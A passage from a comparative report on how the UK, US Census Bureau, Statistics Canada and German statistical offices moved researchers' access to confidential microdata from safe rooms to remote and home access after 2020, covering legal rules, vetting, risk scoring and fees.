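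The designated office is still the default, and each person has to request home access for each project. Researchers have to email the service to find out whether a SecureLab project is eligible. They may not connect from homes abroad, although the Social Sciences & Humanities Open Cloud's *Report on Milestone 29* (2022) describes a trial link between British and German safe rooms.

Since the start of the pandemic, remote connections have become the most common way of using Scotland's National Safe Haven, though researchers can connect from a university office as well as from home. They still apply through eDRIS, and the Public Benefit and Privacy Panel still oversees the service.

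## The US Census Bureau: a pilot that became a permanent programme

The UK Data Service and the Scottish panels had to ask data owners before anyone could work from home. The US Census Bureau had a similar problem, because its safe rooms give access to other federal agencies' records as well as its own. It closed all the rooms in March 2020. By June it was letting more researchers connect from home, but only for projects whose data it could allow outside the rooms on its own authority or with another agency's agreement.

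### A remote desktop inside a locked room

The network's official name is the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). Gray (2020), in *Restricted Access US Census Data and the Federal Statistical RDC Program*, dates the first centre, in Boston, to January 1994. Gray, who directed that centre, counted more than 30 centres by August 2020. A university, a group of universities or a Federal Reserve bank usually houses each centre and shares the costs with the Bureau.

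Researchers in these rooms already used a remote desktop on a thin client, and the rooms held no census or tax files. As late as December 2020, the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2020) stated that researchers could reach the servers "only from within the RDC secure facility", although some were connecting from home by then.

Everyone who uses a room must first obtain Special Sworn Status, which makes them a kind of temporary, unpaid Census employee. The Bureau carries out a security review and an interview, which can take three months or more, and accepts only people who have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life, and anyone who breaks it faces the same penalties as the Bureau's staff: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

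ONS had to rely on agreements with researchers' employers, but the Census Bureau already had direct legal authority over each researcher. That probably made it easier to let them work from home without relying on their employers' computers and networks.

### The pilot before and after the closure

The Bureau already had a pilot scheme, called virtual access, for working outside the rooms. In June 2020 WiscRDC, the centre at the University of Wisconsin, told its users in a notice, *Virtual Access during COVID*, that the Bureau had "expanded" this pilot because rooms across the country were closed or restricted. Madray's *Standard Application Process Pilot*, a Census Bureau report from about the end of 2020, describes the pilot as recent and open to some researchers. Neither source gives a starting date or a number of users, but the pilot was probably new and still small when the rooms closed.

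The wider pilot was open to researchers who already had an approved project. They had to recreate the room's physical restrictions at home, take additional training and accept random audits. The agency in charge of the data also had to agree. Unlike ONS, the Bureau did not ask whether the work was urgent, so a study of commuting could qualify on the same terms as a study of the pandemic. By starting with existing projects, the Bureau gave home access only to people it had already vetted and trained.

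According to the Rocky Mountain centre in Boulder, Colorado, by December 2020 the pilot covered projects that used only data protected by Title 13, the part of federal law that governs the Census Bureau (RMRDC, 2020). Projects that used tax data, or data from the health, labour and economic statistics agencies, were not eligible. Eight of the centre's researchers had home access by then. The Bureau was also working on a procedure to let first-time researchers qualify if they used only Title 13 data.

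Everyone else needed a seat in a research data centre, and seats were scarce. Michigan RDC (2020) had paused every project when it closed, and reopened on 28 July with four workstations. It offered three shifts a day on weekdays and asked each person to book no more than four a week, so its 60 weekly shifts were enough for 15 people to use their full allowance. The centre kept virtual access going after it reopened, which freed seats for researchers who could not work from home.

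### Title 13, Title 26 and the partner agencies

Title 13 makes it illegal to disclose confidential answers to the Bureau's censuses and surveys, and allows their use only for statistical purposes. A project must also benefit the Bureau's own data programmes. Because the Bureau collects these records and is responsible for protecting them, it could decide for itself to allow their use at home. ONS was in the same position with its census records.

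Whether researchers could use a file at home depended more on the law that covered it than on the subject of their research. They could use the Current Population Survey, the main source of US unemployment figures, at home because the Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) under Title 13. They still had to go to a research data centre to use BLS's own records of workplace injuries.

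Title 26 is the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives the Census Bureau information from tax returns for its economic and population censuses and related surveys, and the Bureau must protect it to the IRS's satisfaction. If a file contains any tax information, the tax safeguards apply to the whole file, however little of that information a project uses. They cover much of the Bureau's business data, including the Longitudinal Business Database, which follows individual workplaces over time. An economist who wants to know only how many people worked at a factory before it closed may therefore need IRS approval.

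The Bureau's linked records of employers and employees are built on state unemployment insurance records, and Gray notes that the states that supply those records must also approve projects that use them.

The tax rules require that nobody without authorisation can see a screen that shows tax information. This is harder to ensure in a family home, but it is also a problem in a shared room. The Bureau makes every researcher in its rooms take yearly training on tax data, even those whose projects use none, because they might accidentally see another project's tax records, which cannot happen to someone working alone at home.

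The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) describes the duty to protect tax information in the same words as the 2020 edition. Yet by April 2025 the Bureau had made most of its files with tax information eligible for home access. Evidently the duty did not rule out home access, and the obstacle in 2020 was that the IRS and the Bureau had not yet agreed on safeguards for it, or had not yet tried to.

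### Cameras in the reopened rooms

The health agencies were stricter than the Census Bureau even about work inside the rooms. Before the pandemic, researchers who used data from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) could work only while the room's administrator was present. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency that funds health services, similarly required a Census employee to be on site to monitor the work (HRSA, 2020).

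NCHS reconsidered its rule after the closure. By December 2020, according to RMRDC, researchers on NCHS projects could use the rooms on the same terms as everyone else, which suggests that people on other projects had long been able to work there without an administrator. That same month, HRSA told its researchers to expect new round-the-clock video monitoring. It listed the cameras with masks, assigned seats and booked visits as precautions for researchers' safety.

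For the health agencies, cameras seem to have partly replaced having a person in the room. However, HRSA's notice did not expressly abolish its old rule, and the cameras may not have been new. In a talk four months earlier, Gray had mentioned camera monitoring as an ordinary feature of the rooms, along with the entry badge. The Bureau may only have started to use cameras more, or to rely on them when no staff were present.

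Today the Bureau monitors its rooms centrally by camera, keeps an administrator on site and logs what users do on the server. Desai and colleagues found that nobody regularly watches the camera footage. If so, a camera is a weaker control than a colleague at the next desk. Most researchers can also enter outside working hours, when there is little or no staff support.

### The rules of the current programme

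It is hard to say exactly when the pilot ended. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2023) already described the centres as sites for both in-person and virtual research. Castro (2024), an adviser to the programme, listed virtual access as a standing option for affiliated researchers on qualifying projects. The current rules are in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, which the Bureau last revised in April 2025. A researcher goes through these steps:

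1. Obtain an approved project and Special Sworn Status, and either belong to an institution that supports a centre or pay for a seat.
2. Go to a centre in person for a badge and an orientation, and begin the first project there.
3. Choose a single workspace at home that meets the programme's requirements.
4. Take virtual access training with the centre's administrator and show an understanding of the rules.
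5. Sign a Remote Access Agreement, which confirms that the workspace complies and accepts the penalties for breaking the rules.
6. Let the administrator inspect the workspace by video at least once a year.

The Bureau opened the programme to newcomers, as it had planned in 2020, but they must first visit a centre before working from home. During that visit, an administrator meets them and teaches them the rules of the room before they have to apply those rules alone. Newcomers therefore still need a centre within reach. Home access doesn't remove the cost either, and Gray put the list price for researchers from outside the partner institutions at about $20,000 a year.

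If a researcher moves house, the Bureau suspends home access until it has approved the new workspace. ONS also ties people to one address, but the Census Bureau inspects the room by video as well. The inspection can show whether the desk faces a window or whether the room is also the family's living room, but it provides little evidence of how the researcher behaves during the rest of the year. If someone works from home for 500 hours a year, a half-hour inspection is equivalent to one thousandth of that time.

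According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, from September 2025, approved researchers may reach the virtual desktop from their own computers, which neither ONS nor the UK Data Service now allows. The Bureau blocks internet access while researchers are connected and records what they do on its servers, but screen-capturing software remains a risk, as it was under the UK Data Service's early rules.

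The rules on phones are stricter at home than in the research rooms. Researchers may not have a phone, a tablet or a second computer in the home office. In the rooms, the 2026 handbook lets people keep a phone and listen to downloaded music on it, although the Bureau's web guidance from a few months earlier allowed phones only for emergencies. The stricter home rule makes sense if the Bureau is worried about photographs, since the rooms have cameras and a home office does not. It also makes collaboration harder. Co-authors can share files in their project space on the server, but two people at home have no obvious way to discuss an unchecked result while both look at it.

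The Bureau and its partner agencies decide at their discretion who may work from home. They can refuse someone who meets every condition, and can approve one member of a team but refuse another.

### One health dataset can send a project back to the room

A project is eligible for remote access only if every dataset in it is eligible. Suppose a sociologist in Albuquerque is studying what happens to families after a large local employer closes. She uses confidential records from the decennial census and the American Community Survey, and in this example the Bureau allows remote access to both. New Mexico had no centre in 2022, so she travels to Colorado to get her badge and start the project, then works from home.

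Then she asks to add a restricted NCHS file of death records with county detail, to find out whether people in the affected counties also die younger. NCHS doesn't allow home access through the Census network, so if the agencies approve the addition, the whole project becomes ineligible for home access, including the census records she had been using there. She would have to go back to Colorado even to run a table that uses no death records.

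She could try to set up a second project that uses only the census data and work on it from home, but the Bureau would have to approve it separately, with its own benefits to the Bureau. If a published table of death rates by county were detailed enough, she could ask to bring that in instead of using the restricted file. Neither option would work if her question requires linking one person's census record to the same person's death record.

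NCHS has its own remote system, but it would not solve her problem. It runs on different servers, in Atlanta, and the Census Bureau offers its records only through its own network. The NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026), which covers the federal government's shared application site, advises applicants to check before applying that all their data are available in the same place.

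The ONS rule that a project takes the level of its most restricted dataset has the same effect, but in the US the restrictive dataset may come from an agency that is not otherwise involved in the project.

### Which agencies allow home access

The table compares the Census Bureau's April 2025 list, which covers access through its own network, with the other places of access in NSF's June 2026 guide. The entry on the NCHS enclave also draws on the agency's own presentations.

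| Agency | Home access through the Census network | Other places of access |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Yes, for most files | None listed |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) | Yes | BEA's own network, from the researcher's home |
| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) | Yes | A secure remote service, from an approved computer and private connection |
| NCHS | No | NCHS's own rooms; a virtual enclave |
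| BLS | No | A limited virtual enclave for two datasets |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | No | NCHS's rooms |
| Federal Reserve Board survey unit | No | A room at its headquarters in Washington |

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also refuse remote access to their data. BEA's data were excluded in December 2020, but the agency now allows it.

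BEA and NCSES accept home access while BLS and NCHS refuse it, but different legal penalties do not explain the split. Madray counts all four among the agencies covered by the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). According to the National Academies, deliberate disclosure under CIPSEA carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, the same maximum as under Title 13.

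The Census Bureau lists the refusals without giving reasons, so most of the reasons have to be inferred from what the agencies do elsewhere. BEA, which surveys multinational companies, requires US citizenship and, for anyone who uses its own network from home, a security clearance. In Five Safes terms, it relaxes the control on settings and tightens the one on people. The Federal Reserve Board's survey unit also vets researchers strictly, requiring citizenship and three years' residence out of the past five, but they must still work in its room.

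BLS gives researchers remote access through its enclave to a version of its register of fatal workplace injuries with some details masked, and to a long-running survey of young people with added geographical codes. Some of its other files identify individual workplaces. A workplace's identity is harder to disguise than a person's age, because a large factory may be the only one of its kind in a state. That may be why researchers can use those files only in a physical room, but this is a guess.

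### The health agency's virtual enclave

NCHS has explained its caution in more detail. It began work on a virtual enclave, a remote desktop separate from the Census network, after obtaining funds in November 2020. In *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE) Project Overview*, Russell (2022), who ran the NCHS research data centre, told the agency's advisers that the enclave carried a higher risk of disclosure than a physical room, because NCHS could forbid certain behaviour but would be less able to monitor it. He asked whether the benefits were worth the added risk.

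Virtual access let researchers work at almost any hour, with less travel and no background investigation, so it could attract people who had never used the data. A 2018 law, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, also directed statistical agencies to widen access. Pandemic closures added to the case because, as Russell pointed out, a virtual service would not depend on a room staying open.

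That last argument has a weakness. By 2024, the approved place of work was the premises of the researcher's employer (Russell, 2024, *NCHS Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)*). Researchers could not have used an enclave with that rule in March 2020, when universities and government offices closed along with the safe rooms. NCHS would have had to approve homes at short notice, as ONS and the UK Data Service did.

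The technical controls and output checks resemble those of the UK Data Service's SecureLab, and NCHS has also removed programs such as the Windows screenshot tool. The researcher's employer signs an agreement that forbids photographs of the screen, and NCHS inspects the workplace remotely. Unlike the Census programme, NCHS does not require a background investigation, but researchers must work from their workplace rather than from home.

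In 2022 Russell conceded at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Washington that NCHS could not stop someone from taking a photograph, but said that offenders could be caught, according to the FedScoop news report *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave*. He had seen journal articles based on restricted data whose source the agency could not trace. The enclave had no outside users yet, so the data must have come from somewhere else, which means the older system of rooms and licences had not prevented every breach either. Checking publications can catch people who publish what they took, but it will miss someone who looks up a neighbour and tells nobody.

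The enclave grew slowly. NCHS had paid for ten virtual machines, a number that Russell told the 2022 conference "seems ridiculous" given the likely demand. In March 2024 the enclave had five active projects, four from NCHS's parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and one from the Food and Drug Administration. It cost $370,000 to run that year, or $74,000 per project, though the cost per project would fall as more joined. NCHS charged researchers the same fees for the enclave as for its rooms, and hoped to identify the first users from outside the federal government by late spring.

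### Changes since April 2025

The enclave has since become part of the ordinary application system. A public NSF record (2026) shows an application, received on 15 June 2026, to use restricted data from the national health and nutrition survey through the enclave for six months. *CDC Wants Your Take on Protecting Secret Research Data Forms*, PolicyRisk's summary of a federal notice, describes a separate user agreement for the enclave, on which CDC invited comments until 1 June.

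Some of the guidance is out of date. In May 2026, NCHS's *Location of Access* still said that researchers could use restricted data only in a secure room, and NSF's June guide left the enclave out of its list of places to work. Someone who relied on either could conclude that they had to travel when they might not have to. NCHS's *Preventing Disclosure* (2023) had already included the enclave in its rules for researchers.

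The Census Bureau's own programme has changed less. Its 2026 handbook now has a short section on remote access, which is open to "some researchers, for some projects". NSF's guide says only that home access through the network "may be available". The guide does not list BLS among the agencies that provide data through the centres, although the Bureau's handbook, which is four months older, still has rules for BLS projects.

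For some data, getting access at all has become a bigger problem than where researchers must work. In June 2026 the National Center for Education Statistics was accepting no new applications through the shared site and had paused its reviews. The IRS had postponed its own research programme, in which approved outsiders connect on an IRS-issued laptop.

The Bureau may still change the conditions for everyone. In July 2026 it asked for public comments, due by 8 September, on the security requirements for access to confidential data, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026).

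## Statistics Canada: agency laptops in 2020, a national remote platform later

Like the US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada makes outside researchers a kind of temporary staff. Its *Research Data Centres* explains that they become "deemed employees" after they obtain a security clearance, take training and swear an oath of secrecy. Academics mostly work in safe rooms on university campuses, which the agency runs with a consortium of universities, the Canadian Research Data Centre Network (CRDCN). When those rooms closed in mid-March 2020, Statistics Canada lent laptops to 15 researchers so they could continue their work on COVID-19. The others had to wait or use a substitute that did not let them see the data. A permanent remote service opened to government departments in 2021, but the universities were still waiting for theirs in 2024.

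### Laptops, dummy files and a table service

The Canadian rooms were probably harder to replace than the American ones. The US rooms held no files, and researchers in them already worked on distant servers. CRDCN's *Security Requirements in RDCs and Branches* (2007) required each Canadian centre to pass a security audit before the agency transferred confidential data to it, so the centres held files. Statistics Canada's *Data Access Division Newsletter* (2021) reports that in the summer of 2021 the agency was still buying equipment for central hubs to serve all the centres. University researchers therefore probably had no shared system they could have used from home in 2020.

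That autumn, Statistics Canada's *Microdata Access Division Newsletter* (2020) described the agency's three partial substitutes. The laptops came closest to replacing a data centre room, because they gave researchers remote access to detailed data. Statistics Canada offered them to academics who were contributing to the COVID-19 response, for example by informing public programmes. Six of these academics were at the University of British Columbia, four at McGill, four at Toronto and one at Western. The agency counted four approved projects with remote access during the closures, presumably these researchers' projects.

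ONS also put urgent work first in 2020, but it relied on the employer's computer and signature. Statistics Canada supplied the laptops, so it could choose the software and settings and did not have to inspect a university's network. However, it had to prepare and deliver a laptop for each person, which is manageable for 15 people but much harder for a thousand.

Remote execution was the second substitute. Researchers used dummy files to write code in the statistics packages Stata or SAS. Staff at the centres ran the code on the real data and checked the results. Only active projects that used the 2016 census or the Canadian Community Health Survey could apply. The agency received 33 requests and selected 10. It did not say why it turned down the rest, but staff time may have been the limit, since an analyst had to run the code. The German pension insurance's system ran researchers' code automatically.

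The agency also waived the subscription fee for Real Time Remote Access, an existing automated service that lets users submit SAS programs and get tables back without seeing any records. The agency opened accounts for 25 researchers from the closed centres, and the service produced 1,020 tables for them. The service is limited to descriptive statistics such as counts, averages, percentiles and ratios. A researcher could count the renters who had lost income, but could not estimate how much of the loss was due to occupation after controlling for age and education.

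These measures reached few people. By Statistics Canada's baseline, about 1,000 researchers a year used the university and federal centres before the pandemic. The 15 people with laptops were about 1.5% of that number, and adding the 25 table accounts brings the share to about 4%, if no users overlapped. The ten remote execution projects would add some more.

The rooms also reopened fairly soon. The first university centre had reopened by the end of May, and the federal government's main centre in Ottawa followed on 13 July. By autumn most centres were open, and the agency hoped to open the rest by mid-October. In the UK, ONS's safe rooms were still closed in December. Statistics Canada therefore had less reason to extend home access to ordinary research, though it kept remote execution going because distancing rules had reduced the number of seats. It also extended the free table accounts,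 first to March 2021 and later to March 2022.

Statistics Canada called the laptop scheme a "huge success" that had protected confidentiality, but gave no criteria for this judgement. Its annual privacy report (Statistics Canada, 2021) recorded 15 privacy breaches affecting 4,050 people between April 2020 and March 2021. One involved clients' email information and affected 3,949 people. Another, the only one the agency classed as material, was a survey mailing that showed social insurance numbers through the envelope window. The report gives no details of the other 13. Nothing in it suggests a leak from a borrowed laptop, but 15 careful users would be unlikely to cause one in a few months.

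### A score for every file

By 2020 the agency had a method for deciding which files people could use outside a safe room. The agency had traditionally treated information as either confidential or not, and kept the two kinds on separate networks. *The Framework behind the Confidentiality Classification Tool and its Role in Modernization* (Duggan, Gambino and colleagues, 2018) describes the replacement, a spreadsheet that scores each file from 0 to 9. Staff who know the file answer four questions about how someone could learn a confidential fact from it. They answer "high" if this would take little effort, "medium" if some, and "low" if a lot. Each answer is worth a number of points.

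| Type of disclosure | How someone could learn the fact | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Directly, for example from a name in the file | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Attribute | By putting together details such as age, job and place | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Inferential | By drawing a conclusion that is very probably true | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Residual | By combining the file with other published or available information | 0 | 1 | 3 |

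The four numbers add up to the disclosure risk, D, which cannot exceed 10. A "high" for identity reaches the limit by itself.

Staff then rate sensitivity, S, by the harm someone could reasonably expect if the information came out with a name attached. S is 5 for severe harm to a person or business, 4 for considerable harm, 3 for embarrassment or damage to reputation, 2 for minimal harm and 1 for information already public. The spreadsheet multiplies D by S and converts the product into the score. A product of 0 gives a score of 0, 1–3 gives 1, 4–6 gives 2, 7–9 gives 3, 10–14 gives 4, 15–20 gives 5, 21–29 gives 6, 30–35 gives 7, 36–44 gives 8 and 45–50 gives 9.

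Staff scoring a file have to ignore every safeguard outside it, such as locked rooms and training. The score therefore covers only the "safe data" part of the Five Safes, and the agency can set the other controls separately. The spreadsheet also leaves out the harm that a leak would do to Statistics Canada, because the agency considers that harm significant for every file.

With these weights, removing names limits how high a file can score. If identity risk is low, D is at most 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. Even with severe sensitivity, the product is then at most 40, for a score of 8. A file can score 9 only if someone could directly identify people in it with no more than some effort.

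The scores are calculated from judgements, so they are less precise than they look. The people who make these judgements know their data and can ask experts, but need not be experts in disclosure themselves. Their director signs off the assessment, and an internal committee compares scores across the agency and hears appeals.

### From the score to a place

The agency gives each researcher an accreditation level from 0 to 4 as a measure of trust. The table combines that level with the file's score, following Statistics Canada's evaluation of the remote access project. An open office means a desk in a cubicle, and a closed office means a personal office or a conference room.

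| File score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Safe room | Open office | Open office | Open office |
| 5 | Safe room | Closed office | Open office | Open office |
| 6–7 | Safe room | Closed office | Closed office | Closed office |
| 8 | Safe room | Safe room | Safe room | Safe room |
| 9 | Headquarters only | Headquarters only | Headquarters only | Headquarters only |

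People at level 0 cannot access any files. Level 4 allows access in the same places as level 3, though the agency marks the use of open offices at level 4 as being for experimental research.

Researchers gain the most when they move from trust level 1 to level 2, which first lets them work outside the safe room. Above level 2, a higher level makes a difference only for files that score 5. Under the Five Safes, very trustworthy people could make up for a less secure setting, but under this table even the most trusted researchers can use a file that scores 8 only in the safe room.

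Suppose an economist at level 2 wants to know whether poor internet access keeps low-income people from getting psychiatric treatment. She needs three files. The ratings in this example are invented.

| File | Identity | Attribute | Inferential | Residual | D | S | D × S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of internet use | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Family incomes | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
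| Psychiatric admissions | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 8 |

She could analyse the survey in an open office and the incomes in a closed one. The highest score in a project determines where all the work takes place, so with both files she would need the closed office. Once she adds the admissions file, she has to do everything in a safe room, including tables that use only the survey. If the rule used the average of the three scores, which is 5, she could stay in the closed office. Dropping the admissions file would let her leave the safe room, but a promotion to level 4 would not.

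A single judgement can also change the result. If the assessor had rated the residual risk of the admissions file as medium instead of high, D would be 6, the product 30 and the score 7. She could then have used all three files in a closed office.

The highest-score rule is simple to apply and resembles the rules at ONS and the Census Bureau. It adds nothing to the score for the number of files, although linking several moderately detailed files can make a person easier to recognise than any one of them would. The residual question covers this risk only if the assessor thought of the combination in advance.

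### The remote plan before the pandemic

Statistics Canada decided to develop virtual access in 2017, as part of a wider modernisation. It called the project the Virtual Data Lab and began at the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation (CMHC), the federal housing agency. CMHC staff first used a safe room at their headquarters in Ottawa. The next step was to let them use less sensitive files elsewhere in the building.

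Statistics Canada's privacy assessment of that step describes a remote desktop that staff reached on encrypted devices supplied by the agency, while the data stayed on its central servers. The agency allowed only files on less sensitive topics, or files it had made safer by altering some values, removing sensitive variables or grouping them more coarsely. It rated the risk of a privacy breach as very low and was prepared to accept the remaining risk. Statistics Canada listed the assessment in its privacy report for the year that ended in March 2020, so most or all of the work on it was done before the rooms closed.

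The evaluation, whose evidence also predates the closure, found that users were asking for remote access at any hour. The planned platform, hosted on a commercial cloud, would eventually let them connect from their own devices if a file's score allowed it, but the agency hadn't set a date for that.

The 2020 laptops used much the same method as the CMHC project, with an agency device and a remote connection. That probably helped the agency equip 15 academics at short notice. The users and their locations were new. At CMHC, a federal employer controlled the building, whereas the academics were working while their campuses were largely shut.

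### How far the emergency sped it up

In an update to the evaluation, the agency said the project team had met urgent needs after March 2020 while also accelerating development. The agency quickly obtained approval to store confidential information in the cloud. In July 2020 it gave five people access to a cloud workspace with non-confidential data for a project on opioids, and in mid-September it gave five accredited researchers access to confidential data of low sensitivity. In the year to March 2021 it also completed a privacy assessment of authorised workspaces in general, not only those at CMHC.

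But the project did not finish earlier than planned. The business plan had aimed to increase the number of people using data virtually by 31 March 2021. In the summer of 2021, the agency expected the platform to go into production that October. The platform might have been delayed further without the pandemic. The evaluators had already found that the timelines were unclear and that the team had no fallback if a component arrived late. The evidence supports the claim that the emergency sped up testing and approvals, but it does not show that the platform opened any sooner.

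The agency was also building more safe rooms during the pandemic. It prepared one at the Bank of Canada with eight workstations, where staff could use business data under virtual monitoring. It trained provincial ministry employees to supervise rooms in their own offices, and by summer 2021 two such rooms were running, in British Columbia and Alberta. These rooms brought the data closer to government users but did not let them work from home.

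### The Virtual Data Lab

The Virtual Data Lab opened in 2021. It runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Modernizing Access to Statistics Canada's Microdata Files*, an agency abstract for a 2023 statistics congress, and is available at any hour. Before the launch, the agency began moving people from agency devices to the cloud platform, starting with CMHC.

The lab serves government departments and other organisations. Jeglic (2024), in *Leveraging data for impact analysis*, a presentation for federal staff by an assistant director at Statistics Canada, gives the conditions for using it. The organisation must:

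- sign an agreement with Statistics Canada;
- obtain accreditation as a known and trusted body;
- appoint a data access liaison, a member of staff who deals with the agency about access.

Researchers must become deemed employees, complete training and pass a test, and have an approved project with no conflict of interest. Those who belong to an accredited organisation receive a higher accreditation level.

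People who meet these conditions can work in an authorised workspace, which Jeglic defines as a closed office or conference room on the organisation's premises, or a private space in the researcher's home. The evaluation's table had mentioned only offices and safe rooms. The newer definition treats a home like a closed office, so researchers don't need to show that they cannot come in. The most sensitive files must still be used in safe rooms, but if the table still applied unchanged, a researcher at level 2 or above could work at home with files that score up to 7.

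A private space at home can be quieter than a shared office, as Henderson found in Scotland. But an employer can control who enters its conference room and cannot control who enters a home. The agency shares this risk with the organisation, which becomes accountable for overseeing its own users. Two-factor login and system monitoring add further protection. Jeglic's conditions do not include a video inspection of the home, which the US Census Bureau carries out every year.

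From April 2023, a basic project in the lab cost 13,500 Canadian dollars a year for one to three researchers sharing up to 1,440 hours. Split evenly, that gave a team of three 480 hours each, about a quarter of a full-time working year. The fee was the same in the federal safe room, so researchers had no financial reason to choose one over the other.

### The university platform and its delays

Universities got a separate system, the virtual Research Data Centre, though the agency planned for the two systems to share one way of verifying users and one master store of data. A joint task force of the agency and the universities reported in February 2021. That summer Statistics Canada expected to test the system at McMaster University and start moving the other centres to it in spring 2022.

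The platform's planned launch date changed several times. In 2022 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), a federal body that helps fund the network, published news of a 2023 launch. CRDCN's *About the virtual Research Data Centre (vRDC)* later gave mid-2024 as the completion date, but CRDCN still called the platform "upcoming" when it introduced new fees in October 2024. CIHR's *Canadian Research Data Centre Network (CRDCN)* then gave 2025 as the start of remote access.

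Even then the change reached each centre separately, and CRDCN promised to give researchers a page of instructions about six weeks before their centre moved. The University of Toronto's *RDC News* first told researchers to expect a week's closure in June 2025, and later announced it for 1 to 5 September. Results submitted after 30 May might not be checked until after the move. The new platform reached Toronto's researchers about five and a half years after the rooms closed.

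These notices don't include reasons for the delays, but the size of the job probably caused much of them. The agency could open the Virtual Data Lab, a new system, to one department at a time. But the university platform had to replace the storage, computing and networks of a service that already had more than 2,200 users, and university IT and buildings staff had work to do at each existing centre. The work was finished years after the emergency ended, which suggests that the pandemic was not enough to change the service quickly once the researchers' ordinary rooms had reopened.

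### What the 80% figure covers

CRDCN says that researchers will be able to use about 80% of datasets from an authorised workspace, such as an office or home, while CIHR says "up to 80%". Statistics Canada considers the remaining datasets highly sensitive because of the risk of disclosure and the subject of the data.

Both figures refer to datasets, and they are a poor guide to the share of researchers who can work from home, because a project that uses even one highly sensitive file has no remote access. If a project used three files chosen at random, the chance that all three were eligible would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For five files it would be about 33%. Real projects do not choose files at random, and people who study a sensitive subject tend to use several sensitive files together, which leaves more of the other projects fully eligible. But if the most sensitive files are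 also the most popular, fewer projects would qualify.

### Who can connect in 2026

Under CRDCN's *Access and fee-for-service (AFFS) policy*, remote access is also limited to employees and students of institutions that have signed an agreement with the network. The list of signatories dated 24 March 2026 has 35 institutions. Eight affiliates, including Concordia University and Wilfrid Laurier University, had not signed by then, so their researchers had to use a safe room regardless of their files' scores. The same happened in the UK to researchers whose employers had no agreement with ONS.

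The agreement also affects the cost. Staff at a signed institution pay nothing for their own academic research, because the network or the university covers the 3,620 Canadian dollars a year that each project costs. An academic from any other institution, such as a small university that has not joined, pays 2,260 dollars to set up a project and 6,117 dollars a year, and can only work in a room, not remotely. CRDCN set the fees partly to encourage more institutions to join.

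Researchers who qualify for remote access provide their own computers. The permanent service is therefore less strict about devices than the emergency one, for which the agency supplied every laptop, and less strict than ONS and the UK Data Service, which now require a computer from the employer. The agency had planned for personal devices before the pandemic, so the emergency does not fully explain the change. Personal devices make a national service much cheaper to run, but as in the US, the agency does not control what other software is on the machine.

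Newcomers must also go through a stricter personal check than most British researchers do, with fingerprints, a background check and a credit history report. Before they could work from home, all of Toronto's researchers had to attend training on the new system, sign further forms and collect their login details in person at the centre. The US programme also required researchers to visit a centre first.

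To limit licensing costs, CRDCN allows only three people per contract to have logins unless it approves more. Other team members can be "viewers", who must be deemed employees and be named on the contract. Viewers cannot log in, and can see the data only when they are in the same secure place as a colleague who has a login. Unlike home users in the US programme, the two may discuss protected information by phone.

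The rooms are still open. In October 2026 York University's *Statistics Canada Research Data Centre* described the new platform as in effect and listed the room's hours as nine to five, Tuesday to Friday. Staff helped people in person on Wednesdays and Fridays, and remotely on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The platform also runs the terminals inside the rooms, so a centre can adopt it without everyone there starting to work from home.

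## Germany: closed rooms and a slower change in law and practice

Statistics Canada responded to the closures by lending laptops to 15 researchers. The German statistical offices could not have done this with their most detailed records, because federal law lets outside researchers see those records only inside secured areas of the offices. Two of Germany's main providers of official microdata later opened remote desktops, but with altered or less detailed files. In 2026, neither allowed researchers to connect from home.

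### Many centres under different laws

The German Data Forum (RatSWD) advises the federal and state governments on research data and accredits research data centres. It had accredited 40 by July 2021. Some belong to institutes that run their own surveys, and others to public bodies that hold administrative records.

The Federal Statistical Office and the offices of the German states opened their research data centres in 2001 and 2002. Together they offer more than 90 sets of statistics and have safe rooms at more than 20 sites. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, founded its own centre in 2004. The centre's head, Dana Müller, told the institute's magazine, IAB-Forum, in April 2024 that it had started with a single workstation in a colleague's office. In the second half of 2023, 1,409 researchers used the centre's data.

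Müller also pointed out that the centres work under different laws. The Federal Statistics Act governs the statistical offices, and the Social Code governs IAB. Changing one law would not open the files held under the other, so home access to both collections needed two legal solutions.

### The rule about secured areas

Section 16(6) of the Federal Statistics Act, quoted in *Statistische Geheimhaltung* (Heinzl, 2019), distinguishes two kinds of microdata. Formally anonymous records leave out only names and addresses. In the invented town, the vet's row would still show her occupation, age, income and diagnosis. Records are de facto anonymous if matching them to a person would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

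The federal and state statistical offices may send de facto anonymous records to universities and independent research institutes, but they may show researchers formally anonymous records only in specially secured areas within the offices.

A remote desktop keeps the data on the server, and British and American agencies relied on this when they allowed home access. But under the prevailing legal view in Germany, letting someone look at data counts as transmitting them, according to *Ein Remote-Desktop-Zugang zu amtlichen Mikrodaten in Deutschland* (vom Berge, Brenzel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by staff of the two services. Showing a formally anonymous row on a university screen therefore falls under the Act's ban on sending detailed files.

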